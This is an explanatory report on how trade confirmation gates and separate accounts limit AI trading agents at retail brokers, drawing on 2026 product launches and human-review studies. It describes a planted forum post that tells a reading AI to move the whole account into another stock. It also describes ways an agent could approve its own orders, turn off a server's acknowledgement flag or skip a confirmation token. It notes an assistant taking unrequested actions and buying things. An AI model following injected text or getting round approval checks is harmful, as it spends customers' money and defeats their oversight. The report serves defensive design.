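# Trade confirmation and separate accounts as controls on AI trading agents

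## AI trading agents and the route an order takes to the market

An AI trading agent is a language model connected to tools for reading market and account data and drafting or placing orders. The model is usually a general-purpose one, such as Anthropic's Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models, and becomes a trading agent when it is connected to a brokerage account. A customer's instruction in plain English may later result in a new holding in the account.

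Automatic trading existed long before AI agents. Professional firms have run trading algorithms for decades, and ordinary investors have long been able to schedule monthly purchases of an index fund. These programs follow a rule written by a person, the same way every time. An AI trading agent works out its steps each time from the instruction and whatever it has just read, so the same instruction can lead to different orders on different days.

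Since spring 2026, several retail brokers have let customers connect AI trading agents to real money, and they rely on two controls to protect it. A confirmation gate holds an agent's proposed order until someone or something approves it. A cordoned account is a separately funded account or sub-account, and the agent may trade only in that account. Following a single order from start to finish shows what each control can stop.

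### From instruction to fill

Suppose a customer has put $2,000 into an account that an agent is allowed to use. A stock trades at $50, and the customer types, "Buy $500 of this stock if it falls 2%."

The sentence goes first to the AI application the customer typed it into. This may be Claude, OpenAI's coding tool Codex or, since late September, an agent inside the app of the US retail broker Robinhood. The application passes the sentence to the model with a list of the broker's tools. For outside applications, the list usually comes through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications call the tools of other services. The broker runs an MCP server that describes each tool and the inputs it needs. One tool fetches a quote, for example, and another places an order. The model can access the account only by writing a structured request, or tool call, which the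 application sends to the broker's server. The server's reply comes back to the model as text.

Here the first call fetches the price. The customer didn't say which price the two percent should be measured from, so the model has to choose. It could be the price when the customer typed the request, yesterday's close or the day's high. If the model uses the current price of $50, the trigger is $49.

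The agent also has to choose an order type. A market order buys at once, at whatever price sellers are offering. A limit order sets the worst acceptable price, in this case the most the customer will pay, and stays open until somebody will trade at that price or a better one. The agent could place a limit order at $49 straight away, or it could check the price every few minutes and send a market order once the stock reaches $49.

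On a quiet day, a limit order at $49 gives nearly the same result as an agent that watches the price and sends a market order when it reaches $49. Five hundred dollars buys 10.2 shares at that price, so a limit order in whole shares comes to 10 shares and $490. But a limit only caps the price, so if bad news breaks overnight and the stock opens at $44, the limit order fills at about $44. The customer, who asked to buy after a 2% drop, then owns a stock that has dropped 12%. An agent that was checking prices might have picked up the news and held off, but it might also not have been running. Colin Edsman, a hairstylist whom the Wall Street Journal interviewed for an article that the Hindustan Times republished, runs his three Claude agents from a laptop on his kitchen table. With a market order, the price can also move between the agent's last check and the purchase.

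An agent that follows the market has to read a lot of text written by strangers. The Hindustan Times article mentions using agents to monitor the president's social-media posts for trading signals. Robinhood's in-app agents can draw on research from 11 outside providers, according to TradingPedia's *Robinhood Rallies on AI Agents and 24/7 Trading Shift* (2026). All of this reaches the model as text alongside the customer's instruction, and models do not reliably keep the two apart. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone plants text in material an agent reads and the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, a forum post about a stock could include a line instructing any AI that reads it to put the whole account into a different stock. If the agent follows that instruction, nothing further along the order's route looks odd, because the resulting tool call is well formed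 and travels over a connection the customer authorized.

When the agent is ready to trade, it writes the order as a tool call. The call serves as an order ticket, stating the instrument, side (buy or sell), quantity, order type, price and duration. A confirmation gate sits between this ticket and the market. It can be in the AI application, which holds back the tool call until the customer agrees, but then it covers only the orders that pass through that application. A gate at the broker, which holds the ticket after receiving it, can cover every order that arrives over the connection. The order type also changes what the customer approves. With the limit order, the customer agrees to $49 in advance. With the watch-and-buy version, the request for approval comes after the stock has fallen, whatever the hour.

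Next, the broker checks which account the order is for. If the agent has a separate account, it is permitted to trade only in that account, and the broker refuses its orders for any other. The agent may still be able to read the user's other accounts. The Information reported in July that agents on Robinhood can analyze holdings across all of a user's accounts but trade only with the money in the dedicated one.

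The broker then runs the checks it applies to any order, whoever sent it. The most basic check compares the order's cost with the account's buying power, which is the value of trades the broker will accept from the account, including any borrowed money. With $2,000 in cash and no borrowing, buying power is $2,000 and the $490 order passes. Borrowing from the broker against the account, known as margin, raises buying power. US rules generally let a customer borrow up to half the purchase price of a stock, so $2,000 can buy $4,000 of shares, and losses can then exceed the deposit.

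Pre-trade limits also belong at this stage. A pre-trade limit is a rule in code outside the model that can reject an order before it reaches the market. If the customer caps each order at $600, the rule allows the $490 purchase but rejects an injected order for the full $2,000. The wording of the planted text can't change this, because the rule only compares the order's value with the cap. Four injected orders of $500 each would all pass unless a second rule capped the day's total.

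The broker then routes the order to an exchange or a trading firm. Robinhood charges no commission on stocks and collects payments from the firms and exchanges it sends orders to, so it benefits if agents make customers trade more. According to The Information, if agents react to news faster than people do, trading firms will find the agents' orders harder to profit from and may pay less for them.

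The last step is the fill, the execution of the order at a definite price and quantity. Large orders may fill in several pieces. In its May 27 launch announcement, Robinhood (2026) promised a push notification for every trade an agent makes, a live activity feed and a button that disconnects the agent. These can help the customer stop the next order, but the customer can reverse one that has just filled only by selling at the going price.

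### Four degrees of authority

Brokers differ in how far along this route they let agents go. *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude* (Chmiel, 2026) reports that when IG Australia opened its platform to ChatGPT in late May, it kept the MCP connection read-only. The AI could see positions and market sentiment but could not execute trades. An agent on such a connection can still give bad advice, but the customer has to place any trade themselves.

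Interactive Brokers lets Claude draft orders, but only the client can submit them. The drafts appear in a separate tab of the trading platform. At launch, Claude could draft market or limit orders for stocks and exchange-traded funds, and could also read the client's positions, open orders, trade history and margin data. Chmiel notes that clients link their existing account and don't have to fund a separate one.

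Robinhood makes approval optional. According to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026), the agent gets a dedicated account, and customers who use the in-app version can limit how much it trades at a time and require it to seek final approval before each transaction. A customer who leaves the approval setting off gives the agent standing permission to trade without asking each time. Some features make little sense without this permission, such as "Loops", which are recurring tasks that can check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold, or run a strategy overnight while the customer is asleep.

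Two of the best-known products protect customers in nearly opposite ways. Interactive Brokers requires the client to confirm each order but doesn't give the agent a separate account, so if the client approves a bad draft without reading it properly, the order draws on the client's ordinary account. Robinhood gives the agent a separate account and makes confirmation optional, so a bad order may go through without anyone's approval, but it draws on the account that the customer funded for the agent.

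Webull is the nearest current example of trading with no approval step. The Hindustan Times article lists Webull and Robinhood among the brokers that let customers connect Claude, Codex or another agent, which can then buy and sell on its own. The article does not mention an approval step at Webull, but that is only weak evidence that Webull does not offer one as a setting.

Dean Ahrens, a 19-year-old investor and content creator in the same article, has a Codex agent that searches data on options trades for big, aggressive bets, probably made by institutions. It scores them, checks the best candidate against a list of criteria and buys. The only check he describes is one the agent carries out itself. Ahrens said his account at the broker Public had grown from $3,000 to $8,000 in a few months, but one trader's report of a good run is weak evidence of how such agents do in general.

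An agent's permissions therefore depend on the customer's settings as well as on the broker. One Robinhood customer may approve every order while another approves none, and an outside observer can't tell their accounts apart.

### The 2026 launches and the number of users

Moomoo, a trading platform with a US arm, made agentic trading available in April. Spotware opened its cTrader platform to agents through two MCP servers during the spring, and IG Australia launched a read-only link in late May. Robinhood launched its MCP connection on May 27, at first for stocks only. By July it had added options and was planning to add crypto. A Robinhood executive said in Bloomberg Law's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) that early uses included rebalancing and testing investment hypotheses. Within days of Robinhood's launch, Interactive Brokers had its Claude integration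 running, while its connections to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were still awaiting certification.

Robinhood's May version was fiddly to set up, which presumably kept most beginners out. "This is not in the app," its chief financial officer, Shiv Verma, told an investor conference, according to MarketBeat's *Robinhood Markets Bets on Agentic AI Trading*. He said the product was for developers and people already comfortable with AI, not for novice investors. On September 29, Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, which is built into the app, avoids that set-up, and can analyze the market, build strategies and trade around the clock. Roberts reported that all of the company's roughly 29 million customers would get access that week, with a choice of OpenAI and Anthropic models and the cheapest one free until the end of the year. Customers can give instructions as simple as "Buy $200 of Ford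 stock". Roberts called Robinhood the only brokerage so far to offer nontechnical agents at scale, while eToro, Public and Coinbase let customers connect their own agents.

Take-up is growing quickly from a very small base. Robinhood counted more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, equal to about 0.25% of its 27.7 million customers at the time. By late September, more than 150,000 customers, or roughly 0.5%, had opened one.

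The newest figure comes from Robinhood's third-quarter earnings call, which PYMNTS's *Robinhood Looks Beyond Crypto to Banking and Agentic Trading* (2026) dates to October 27. Chief executive Vlad Tenev said on the call that customers held more than $250 million in agentic accounts. These accounts start at zero, he said, so customers had to choose to move the money in, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese-language transcript of the call. Divided among 150,000 customers, $250 million is about $1,700 each, or less if the number of customers has grown since September. By comparison, Robinhood's automated investing service, which manages portfolios for a fee, held about $5,600 per customer in April. Most people seem to be giving their agents modest sums, though some accounts could be very large.

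Roberts wrote that agents were "transacting" on Robinhood nearly 30 million times a day, and the number has been widely repeated. TradingPedia gives the same figure for tool queries, which is far more plausible because it works out to about 200 a day for each customer with an agentic account. Every price check is a query. The agent in the example above checks the stock every five minutes, so it would make 78 queries in a six-and-a-half-hour trading day even if it placed no orders.

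These figures don't measure trades, and some of the accounts may make very few. Abhishek Fatehpuria, a Robinhood vice president, told The Information that some customers appeared to use their agentic accounts mainly for research. Others were comparing an agent's results with their own, or having different agents compete.

The boldest estimate comes from Neil McDonald, Moomoo's US chief executive, who thinks agents could execute some 20% of the brokerage's trading volume by the end of the year, according to the Hindustan Times article. He has a product to sell, and no published count from Moomoo accompanies the estimate. Because the estimate is of volume, not customers, a fairly small group of very active agents could be enough to reach 20%.

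## How a two-step trade confirmation works

In a two-step trade confirmation, the agent drafts a trade, and nothing goes to the market until a second step turns the draft into an order. Online banking works similarly. One screen shows the amount and the recipient, and the customer then presses a button to send the money. But an agent that can write the draft can sometimes carry out the second step too.

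### From draft to order

The full sequence has five steps: propose, preview, approve, re-check and submit. In the earlier example, the agent wants to buy 10 shares of a $50 stock at a limit of $49, using an account that holds $2,000.

The agent proposes the trade by sending the broker an order ticket, which the broker doesn't act on yet. The broker first prepares a preview. It works out that the shares will cost up to $490, compares this with the account's buying power and adds any warnings. Somebody then approves or rejects the ticket. The approval must take a form that the broker's computers can check, such as a button press in the broker's app or a code returned with the order. If the ticket is approved, the broker checks it again, because hours may have passed since the preview and the customer may have spent the cash on something else. If the ticket still passes, the broker submits it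 to the market.

A product can include all five steps without involving a person if the agent can supply the approval itself, which makes the gate agent-clearable. Such a gate can still catch mistakes, because the agent has to look at the broker's figures before it orders and may notice that it typed 100 shares instead of 10. However, it does little against an agent that somebody has steered toward the wrong trade. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) scored 26 systems for trading options with AI and found only three that require a person to approve every order in every documented configuration.

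### Interactive Brokers: only the client can submit

At Interactive Brokers, the agent only drafts the order, which appears in a tab called AI Instructions. According to *How to Connect Claude AI and ChatGPT to Your IBKR Account* (Praissman, 2026), the client then reviews the draft and either edits it in the order-entry area, discards it or submits it.

The client submits the order from the broker's own platform, so the confirmation step works the same way whichever AI application drafted the order. This matters more now than it did at launch. Interactive Brokers' product page, *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*, now lists ChatGPT and Grok alongside Claude, and any other application that supports MCP can also connect. Interactive Brokers doesn't have to trust each application to ask its user for permission, because none of them can submit an order through this connection.

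Approval and submission are also a single action here. The client looks at the order form, perhaps changes the quantity, and sends what is on the screen, so the agent can't alter the order in between. The draft may be old, though. If the agent wrote it on Monday evening and the client opens the tab on Tuesday morning, the reasons for the trade may no longer hold.

### Robinhood: the default depends on the agent

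Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, a support page from June, lists one tool that lets outside agents simulate a stock order and see any warnings, and another that places the order. A cautious agent would run the simulation, show the customer the result and wait for approval before placing the order. The page doesn't describe anything that enforces this sequence, and it warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has asked it to act without approval. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* still carried the same warning in August.

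In that arrangement, the customer's approval is an ordinary message in the conversation, and the model decides whether a trade needs approval and whether the customer has given it.

Robinhood has since introduced a setting called Trade Approvals. Robinhood says that, for the agents built into its own app, the setting appears during set-up and "defaults to on". Customers can change it at any time. Roberts described confirmation as something users can opt for, which suggests that it is off by default. The company's account is more reliable here, and its product page, *Put institutional power to work*, gives the same default.

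The comparison site Finder, citing Robinhood's documentation, reports that approvals are still rolling out for accounts that connect an outside agent through MCP, and that not all customers have them. New customers who use the in-app set-up get an approval step by default and can remove it, but someone who connected Claude or Codex in the summer may have no approval step at the broker. They can still tell their agent to ask before trading, but then they are relying on the agent to do it.

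Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* describes how the Trade Approvals setting works, though this pre-release version is for employees testing the in-app agent and the terms for customers may differ. With the setting on, the agent presents each trade for review before submitting it. With it off, the agent may submit trades without further review, including through automations that can run as often as every minute. At that rate, an automation could run 390 times in a normal trading day, and it may place more than one trade each time.

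Under those test terms, turning approvals back on stops the agent from sending new instructions but doesn't cancel orders that Robinhood has already received. If the agent had placed the limit order at $49, that order would stay open, and the customer would have to cancel it separately. According to the agreement, people who let the agent trade unattended also may not see the quotes and disclosures they would normally see when placing a trade themselves.

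### tastytrade: the agent collects and spends its own token

The US broker tastytrade has the most elaborate mechanism of the three. Its *MCP Server* documentation describes open-source software that customers run themselves. Before placing an order, the agent must call a dry-run tool, which tests the order without sending it. The tool returns a confirmation token, a code that works once and expires after 60 seconds. The agent then sends the real order with the token attached.

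The token works only for the order that the agent tested, so an agent can't test an order for one share and then use the token to buy a thousand. The server ties the token to a hash of the order's details, a short string that changes if any detail changes.

The agent can still buy a thousand shares if it first tests an order for a thousand. An agent that has fallen for the planted forum post in the earlier example dry-runs the $2,000 order, receives a token and uses it a few seconds later to place the order. The token is valid because the agent tested exactly the order it sent. Wang and Saxena point out that the procedure confirms only that two calls from the same agent are consistent.

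tastytrade doesn't hide the fact that its server can run unattended. Its disclosures describe uses ranging from an assistant whose orders the customer confirms one by one to an automated system the customer builds and operates. In tastytrade's *Agent Quickstart*, a guide written for agents to follow, the company does say that trading with real money "requires explicit human approval". But that is an instruction to the model, and the token contains no evidence that anyone followed it. The same guide shows agents how to send orders straight to tastytrade's programming interface. An agent that holds the customer's credentials could presumably take that route and never need the MCP server's token.

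Five tools that submit or change orders require a token, but the two that cancel orders act on the first call without one. Whether cancelling is safe depends on the order. For example, if the customer has a standing order to sell a stock when it falls to $45, an agent that cancels it removes the customer's protection without placing a trade.

### Standing permission

Turning off Trade Approvals is one way to give an agent standing permission. Telling an outside agent "don't check with me" is another.

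Even a narrow standing permission can easily leave a gap. One of the sample instructions in Robinhood's overview has the agent buy $100 of a stock every time the price drops by 2% or more in a day. The instruction sets the stock, the amount and the trigger, but no end date or total. If the stock has 20 such days, the agent spends $2,000 on a stock that keeps falling. The customer approved all 20 purchases with that one instruction, possibly months earlier.

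A permission switch in the broker's app is much harder to get around than an instruction in a chat, because the broker's software reads the switch and ignores the conversation. The model has to interpret a chat instruction, and "Go ahead and handle it" might refer to one trade or to every later one. The model might also act on planted text that falsely claims the customer has already approved a purchase.

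The crypto exchange Coinbase keeps its limits on agents in the second kind of place. The Paypers' *Coinbase adds Agent Controls for AI trading* reports that customers manage them through their Coinbase account, behind a password and two-factor authentication, so an agent can't change its own permissions. The command-line software from Kraken, another exchange, has weaker protection. By default, its server requires an acknowledgement for each call to a dangerous tool, but anyone starting the server can turn this off with a flag. Kraken recommends the flag only for trusted, controlled environments. Coding agents often have permission to run commands on their user's computer, so one with access to this server could in principle restart it with the flag.

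### Prompts from the AI application and from the broker

A prompt from the AI application can look much like one from the broker, but it gives the customer less information. It shows the tool the model is about to use and the inputs, but not necessarily what the order would do to the account. The application can decide when to ask by using labels that the broker attaches to its tools. tastytrade marks 70 of its 84 tools as read-only and says that applications can approve those automatically. It labels 12 others "destructive" so that the application can show a suitable warning. These labels are only hints, so an application can ignore them and send the order without showing the customer anything.

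Combining the two mechanisms would add customer approval to tastytrade's flow. The agent does the dry run, the application stops the agent's next call and asks the customer, and the order goes out if the customer agrees. However, the token expires 60 seconds after the dry run, so the customer has less than a minute to read the request and answer. If the customer takes longer, for example to look up the stock, the agent has to start again.

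Users can also tell the application to stop asking. In 2025, Claude's desktop app offered "Always allow" alongside "Allow once" when the model tried to use a connected tool. Choosing "Always allow" saves pointless clicks when the tool fetches prices, but when the tool places orders, it permits every later order through that tool, at any size the broker will accept. The broker may never learn that the customer chose this setting. If the customer's Robinhood account also has no Trade Approvals setting yet, the model can place orders without anyone approving them.

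Whether a Coinbase trade made through ChatGPT needs confirmation can depend on how the user connects the two. According to The Paypers' *Coinbase launches trading plugin for ChatGPT*, the exchange's new plugin shows a Coinbase confirmation card in the conversation before it places, edits or cancels an order, but not when it reads a balance. Coinbase's older custom connection, which users set up through ChatGPT's Developer Mode, didn't require approval for each trade.

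OpenAI's plugin guidelines still prohibit services that execute investment trades or transfer money or crypto, The Paypers reports. However, OpenAI's directory includes the Coinbase plugin, which executes investment trades. Neither company has explained how the listing fits the rules. OpenAI may make an exception for services that confirm each trade, or it may not have updated the guidelines.

Even if OpenAI enforced the rule strictly, the rule would control only what appears in the directory. Robinhood and Public both publish instructions for connecting their trading servers to ChatGPT through Developer Mode.

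In 2025, Anthropic's directory policy similarly banned servers that move money or execute financial transactions for users, though the company may have revised it since. The brokers' products are at least consistent with such a rule. Interactive Brokers' connection, which can only draft orders, is in Claude's connector marketplace, as Praissman describes. Robinhood's connection can place orders, and Robinhood tells users of Claude's desktop app to add it by hand as a custom connector.

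Developers can also train a model to ask permission or refuse. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said it had trained the system to request permission before consequential actions such as purchases, and to refuse some high-risk tasks, including bank transfers. This gives the customer some protection with any broker, however the agent places trades. But training only makes the model more likely to ask or refuse, and an attacker can plant text meant to change what it does, so a broker can't treat the training as proof that the customer agreed to a trade.

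### What a gate needs to check

Wang and Saxena recommend that a confirmation travel through a channel the agent does not control, apply to a hash of the order, and show a maximum loss that the broker has calculated. The tastytrade design also requires that the approval work only once, that it expire, and that the broker check the order again before sending it.

An agent can approve its own order unless approval happens through a separate channel. A model that can only make tool calls can't press a button in the broker's app, but some agents can operate a web browser or a whole computer. If the customer is logged in to the broker on that machine, such an agent might be able to click the button itself. Requiring approval on a phone that the agent can't access prevents this.

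The broker also has to control what the customer sees. An agent that writes the summary can describe a $490 purchase when the ticket is for a different trade. In February 2025, people approving a transfer at the crypto exchange Bybit signed a transaction different from the one their screens showed, and thieves took the funds.

An accurate confirmation screen is not enough if the trade ticket can change afterwards. European payment law addresses this problem with a rule called dynamic linking, in force since September 2019. A bank must show the payer the amount and recipient of an online payment and generate an authentication code specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. A thief who intercepts the code for a €50 payment to a bookshop can't use it to send €5,000 somewhere else.

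The rule covers payments, not orders for shares, but the same idea applies to orders. An order has more details to protect, so the approval should cover the account and every field of the order ticket.

Suppose the customer approves an order to buy 10 shares at a limit of $49 each, good for one day. Before submitting the order, the agent reads a planted message and changes only the quantity, from 10 to 40. The order now costs up to $1,960, so it still passes the basic check against the account's $2,000 of buying power. If the broker has recorded only that the customer approved this draft, it sends the order for 40 shares. A broker that tied the approval to a hash of the ticket computes the hash again, finds that it doesn't match the approved one and rejects the order. The approval is then void, and the agent needs a new one for 40 shares.

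The same thing happens when the change is harmless. If the stock hovers at $49.03 and the agent raises the limit to $49.05, the most the customer can pay goes up by only 50 cents in total, but the hash still changes and the customer gets another request. Letting small changes through would require somebody to decide what counts as small, and an attacker could make several small changes in a row. A simpler solution is to put the flexibility in the ticket. A customer who would be happy to pay $49.20 can approve that limit, and the order will still fill for less if the shares are available for less.

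An approval that can be reused is dangerous even if the ticket never changes, because four copies of the $490 order would cost $1,960. This can happen without an attacker. If the connection drops just after the agent submits an order, the agent may receive no reply, assume the order failed and send it again. With a single-use approval, the broker refuses the second copy, and the agent has to find out what happened to the first.

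Expiry matters most for market orders, which have no price limit. A customer who approves buying 10 shares at the market price while the stock trades at $49 expects to spend about $490. If the agent can hold that approval until the next morning and the stock opens at $60 on news of a takeover, the purchase costs $600. The hash still matches because the ticket hasn't changed. A limit order caps the purchase price, but it can still go through after bad news about the stock. tastytrade's 60-second expiry reduces both risks but gives a person little time to think. When a person must approve the trade, a longer period would be better, perhaps 15 minutes for a stock order during trading hours, though the right length depends on the trade.

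The fresh check at submission catches changes in the account since the preview. Suppose the agent drafts two purchases of $1,200 each when the account has $2,000. Each passes its preview, and the customer approves both. After the first one fills, $800 remains, and only this check will stop the second from failing or, in a margin account, from borrowing $400 that the customer never meant to borrow.

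Before submission, tastytrade's server checks an order's quantities against the account's size limits, applies a cap on the order's effect on buying power and refuses orders for frozen accounts. The cap is $50,000 unless the customer changes it, so the default would not protect a $2,000 account. The server also lists any checks it did not run. Otherwise, an agent or a person could take an empty list of warnings to mean that the order had passed every check.

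When shares are bought with cash, the maximum loss is easy to overlook because it equals the purchase price already on the ticket. If the customer buys $490 of stock, the most they can lose is $490. When an option is sold, the maximum loss can be much larger than the amount on the ticket. Suppose the agent drafts the sale of one put option on the $50 stock, at a strike price of $45, for $1 a share. The option covers 100 shares and obliges the seller to buy them at $45 if the option's buyer demands it. The ticket shows the trade as $100 coming in. If the company goes bankrupt and the shares become worthless, the seller must still pay $4,500 for them. After subtracting the $100 received, the loss is $4,400, more than twice what the account holds.

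A customer who would approve "receive $100" might not approve "receive $100, could lose $4,400". The broker has to supply the loss figure, because if the agent supplies it, a mistake or a manipulated tool result can make a dangerous order look safe. The calculation is straightforward, since the ticket and the account's holdings determine the worst possible result when the option expires. Some orders have no maximum loss. Somebody who sells a call option without owning the shares, for example, has to deliver them however high the price goes. Wang and Saxena recommend that brokers reject such an order from an agent unless the customer has separately approved that kind of trading through a step no agent can complete.

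## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

A confirmation gate that no agent can clear still depends on a person rejecting the bad orders. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes one person doing this job for a trading agent over seven and a half weeks. The agent needed permission to change its own strategies for only part of that time. Zhang knows of no earlier published account of the same live trading agent running with and without that requirement.

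### AllPath's approval queue

AllPath is a personal trading agent that Zhang has run since August 2026. It trades a paper account, where orders fill at live market prices with pretend money. A second account mirrors Zhang's real holdings, but AllPath never sends orders from it. Zhang places any approved trade by hand.

Each strategy is a file that contains the reasons for holding a stock and a list of rules, such as selling everything if the price falls below $170. Code that doesn't use a language model checks the rules against live prices every 15 to 60 minutes. When a rule's conditions are met, its settings determine whether the order goes out immediately or waits in a queue for Zhang's approval. One language model chats with Zhang and can propose orders and strategy changes. After the market closes, another reviews the day and can propose changes to a strategy's reasons and rules, but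 it can't change whether orders need approval or whether a strategy is switched on.

The approval screen for an order shows much more information than the order ticket. In Zhang's demonstration example, AMD's stock falls to $154.62, which triggers a rule to buy $2,000 of it below $155. By the time the reviewer opens the screen, the stock trades at $164.15. The screen shows both prices and the 6.2% difference, so the reviewer can quickly see that the dip is over. It also shows the rule behind the order, the number of shares $2,000 would now buy, and whether the market is open.

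For a strategy change, the screen shows the agent's written reason alongside the current and proposed rules. AllPath redoes the comparison each time the screen opens, so if somebody has edited the strategy since the proposal, the reviewer sees what approval would do now.

### Two vetoes and 11 removed rules

From August 11 to 27, every change proposed by the nightly review waited for Zhang's decision. Zhang approved four of the six proposals and rejected two. The median time from proposal to decision was 8.8 hours. The quickest decision took 11 minutes, and the slowest, over a weekend, took 80.7 hours. These times don't show how long Zhang spent reading the proposals.

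The first approved change fixed a serious mistake. Zhang's Nvidia strategy was supposed to stop buying once the stock made up 12% of the account. The rule gave the limit as 12, but the software measured holdings as fractions of the account, so the limit should have been 0.12. No holding could reach 12, so the limit had no effect. The agent found the error itself, and Zhang only had to approve the fix.

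Both rejected proposals came after chip stocks had risen. Zhang's strategies for Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC would add shares only if prices dropped to certain levels, and prices had moved well above them. The agent proposed buying some shares near the current price and, in one case, raising the limit on the holding's size. Both proposals passed every code check. Zhang rejected them, believing that chip stocks move in cycles and that the lower prices would return.

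A code check can detect whether an order exceeds a cap, but it can't decide between two sensible views of the market. The paper doesn't report the account's returns, so it isn't clear that Zhang's view was better. Zhang also wrote down the reason from memory on September 12, about two to three weeks after the decisions.

On the evening of August 27, Zhang removed the gate for the nightly proposals. Over the next five weeks, the agent made 56 changes to its own strategies, each within about two minutes of proposing it. The code checks rejected none of them. A drawdown breaker, which would have restored the gate if the account had fallen far enough, never tripped.

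The 56 changes added 19 rules, and Zhang later removed 11 of them, after a median of 8 days. Four of the 11 removals were a single decision, since the agent had added the same rule to four strategies on August 31 and Zhang deleted it from all four on September 8. Zhang points out that an operator might remove a rule for reasons other than its being wrong. But without the gate, review came about a week after a change took effect instead of before, and the rules could affect trades in the meantime.

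Changes proposed in the chat needed approval throughout. In the same five weeks, Zhang approved 53 of the 57 proposed, rejected one and replaced three with newer drafts before deciding on them. Twelve stock orders also went through the queue during the study, and Zhang approved 11. Altogether, Zhang approved 68 of the 72 proposals that got a decision, or 94%. Most of the proposals came out of Zhang's own conversations with the agent, so Zhang had presumably asked for many of them, and the high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean the review was careless.

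Zhang was also working under unusually good conditions. Zhang built the system, runs it and writes papers about it, and so understands it far better than a typical broker's customer would. Zhang had fewer than two decisions to make a day and no real money at stake, and says that financial stress could make a reviewer either more vigilant or more anxious. The two vetoes show that a person can stop something the code would have let through, but the market changed between the two periods, so comparing them can't show that one arrangement was safer.

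### Failures that left nothing to approve

A reviewer can reject only the trades that the system proposes. AllPath's code for watching prices ignores any strategy whose status is "draft", and for several days all four of Zhang's live strategies had that status. Their stop-losses, the rules that sell a stock once it falls to a set price, were inactive, but every page displayed the strategies as normal. If prices had collapsed, AllPath wouldn't have proposed a sale for Zhang to review. Zhang eventually found the problem by hand and added a "not monitored" label to every page where such a strategy appears.

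In another failure, AllPath displayed an order's submission time as its fill time. Zhang submitted the order at 4:27 p.m. on a Monday, after the market had closed, and it filled at 9:34 the next morning. This kind of error may lead a reviewer to think an order has already filled and judge the next proposal against holdings the account doesn't have yet.

During the weeks of automatic changes, the broker's system returned success messages that contained no order number. AllPath recorded the orders as submitted and used up five one-time rules on trades that never existed. No check caught this, but Zhang noticed it while reading the journal.

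Customers of retail brokers could have similar trouble. If an agent loses its connection or its morning task stops running, it sends no approval requests, which looks to the customer the same as a day when the agent has no trades to propose.

### Approval rates when the requests keep coming

Coding agents can ask a user to approve dozens or hundreds of commands a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. A plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, but the difference suggests that people do object when a request seems worth reading.

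Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate might be about right. To test whether people would notice a dangerous one, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, it replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. About 17% caught it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

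Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the requests with its own automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so customers protecting their savings would probably do better than 13.6%. Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline over a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people.

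In a survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026), 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of agent action without close review. The most common kind, at 36%, was access to the internet, outside services or connected tools. A broker's MCP server would fall into this category.

Being careful in general didn't help much. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to do so than those who didn't (70% against 43%). This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both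 hear of more incidents and approve more requests. The answers are self-reported, and developers may not remember their habits accurately.

The people in a third study are probably closer to a broker's customers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these unrequested actions. Nearly all of them let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was harmless enough, but only 11 of 34 let it buy a $25 lounge pass. About two thirds therefore refused the purchase, a much better result than Anthropic's testers managed.

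A session of 18 requests is too short for fatigue to explain much. Participants in another group answered only 10 requests, because a model approved the routine actions, but they still allowed 46% of the unrequested actions. Asking less often didn't make participants stricter, at least on this small scale.

A last group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that came up. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, and "never" rules blocked some actions before participants could review them. Counting every blocked action as a refusal would still leave the approval rate at 58%. A customer who turns on trade approvals makes much the same choice as "ask", and still has to judge each order well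 when it arrives.

Reviewers' habits can also change over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. From people's earliest reviews to their latest, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

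Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload is the most likely cause of the rise in approvals. They acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved, which would justify approving more of it, and they had no direct measure of its quality. As evidence for habit, they point out that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because reviewers would also comment less if the code had improved.

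Reviewers miss more when approval requests give them poor information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files, and user review played a part in 105. Of those 105, 80 involved a user who had switched to automatic approval, and 31 involved a request that showed the command without its effect on the files. A trading request that shows only a tool call has the same weakness.

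### Automation bias

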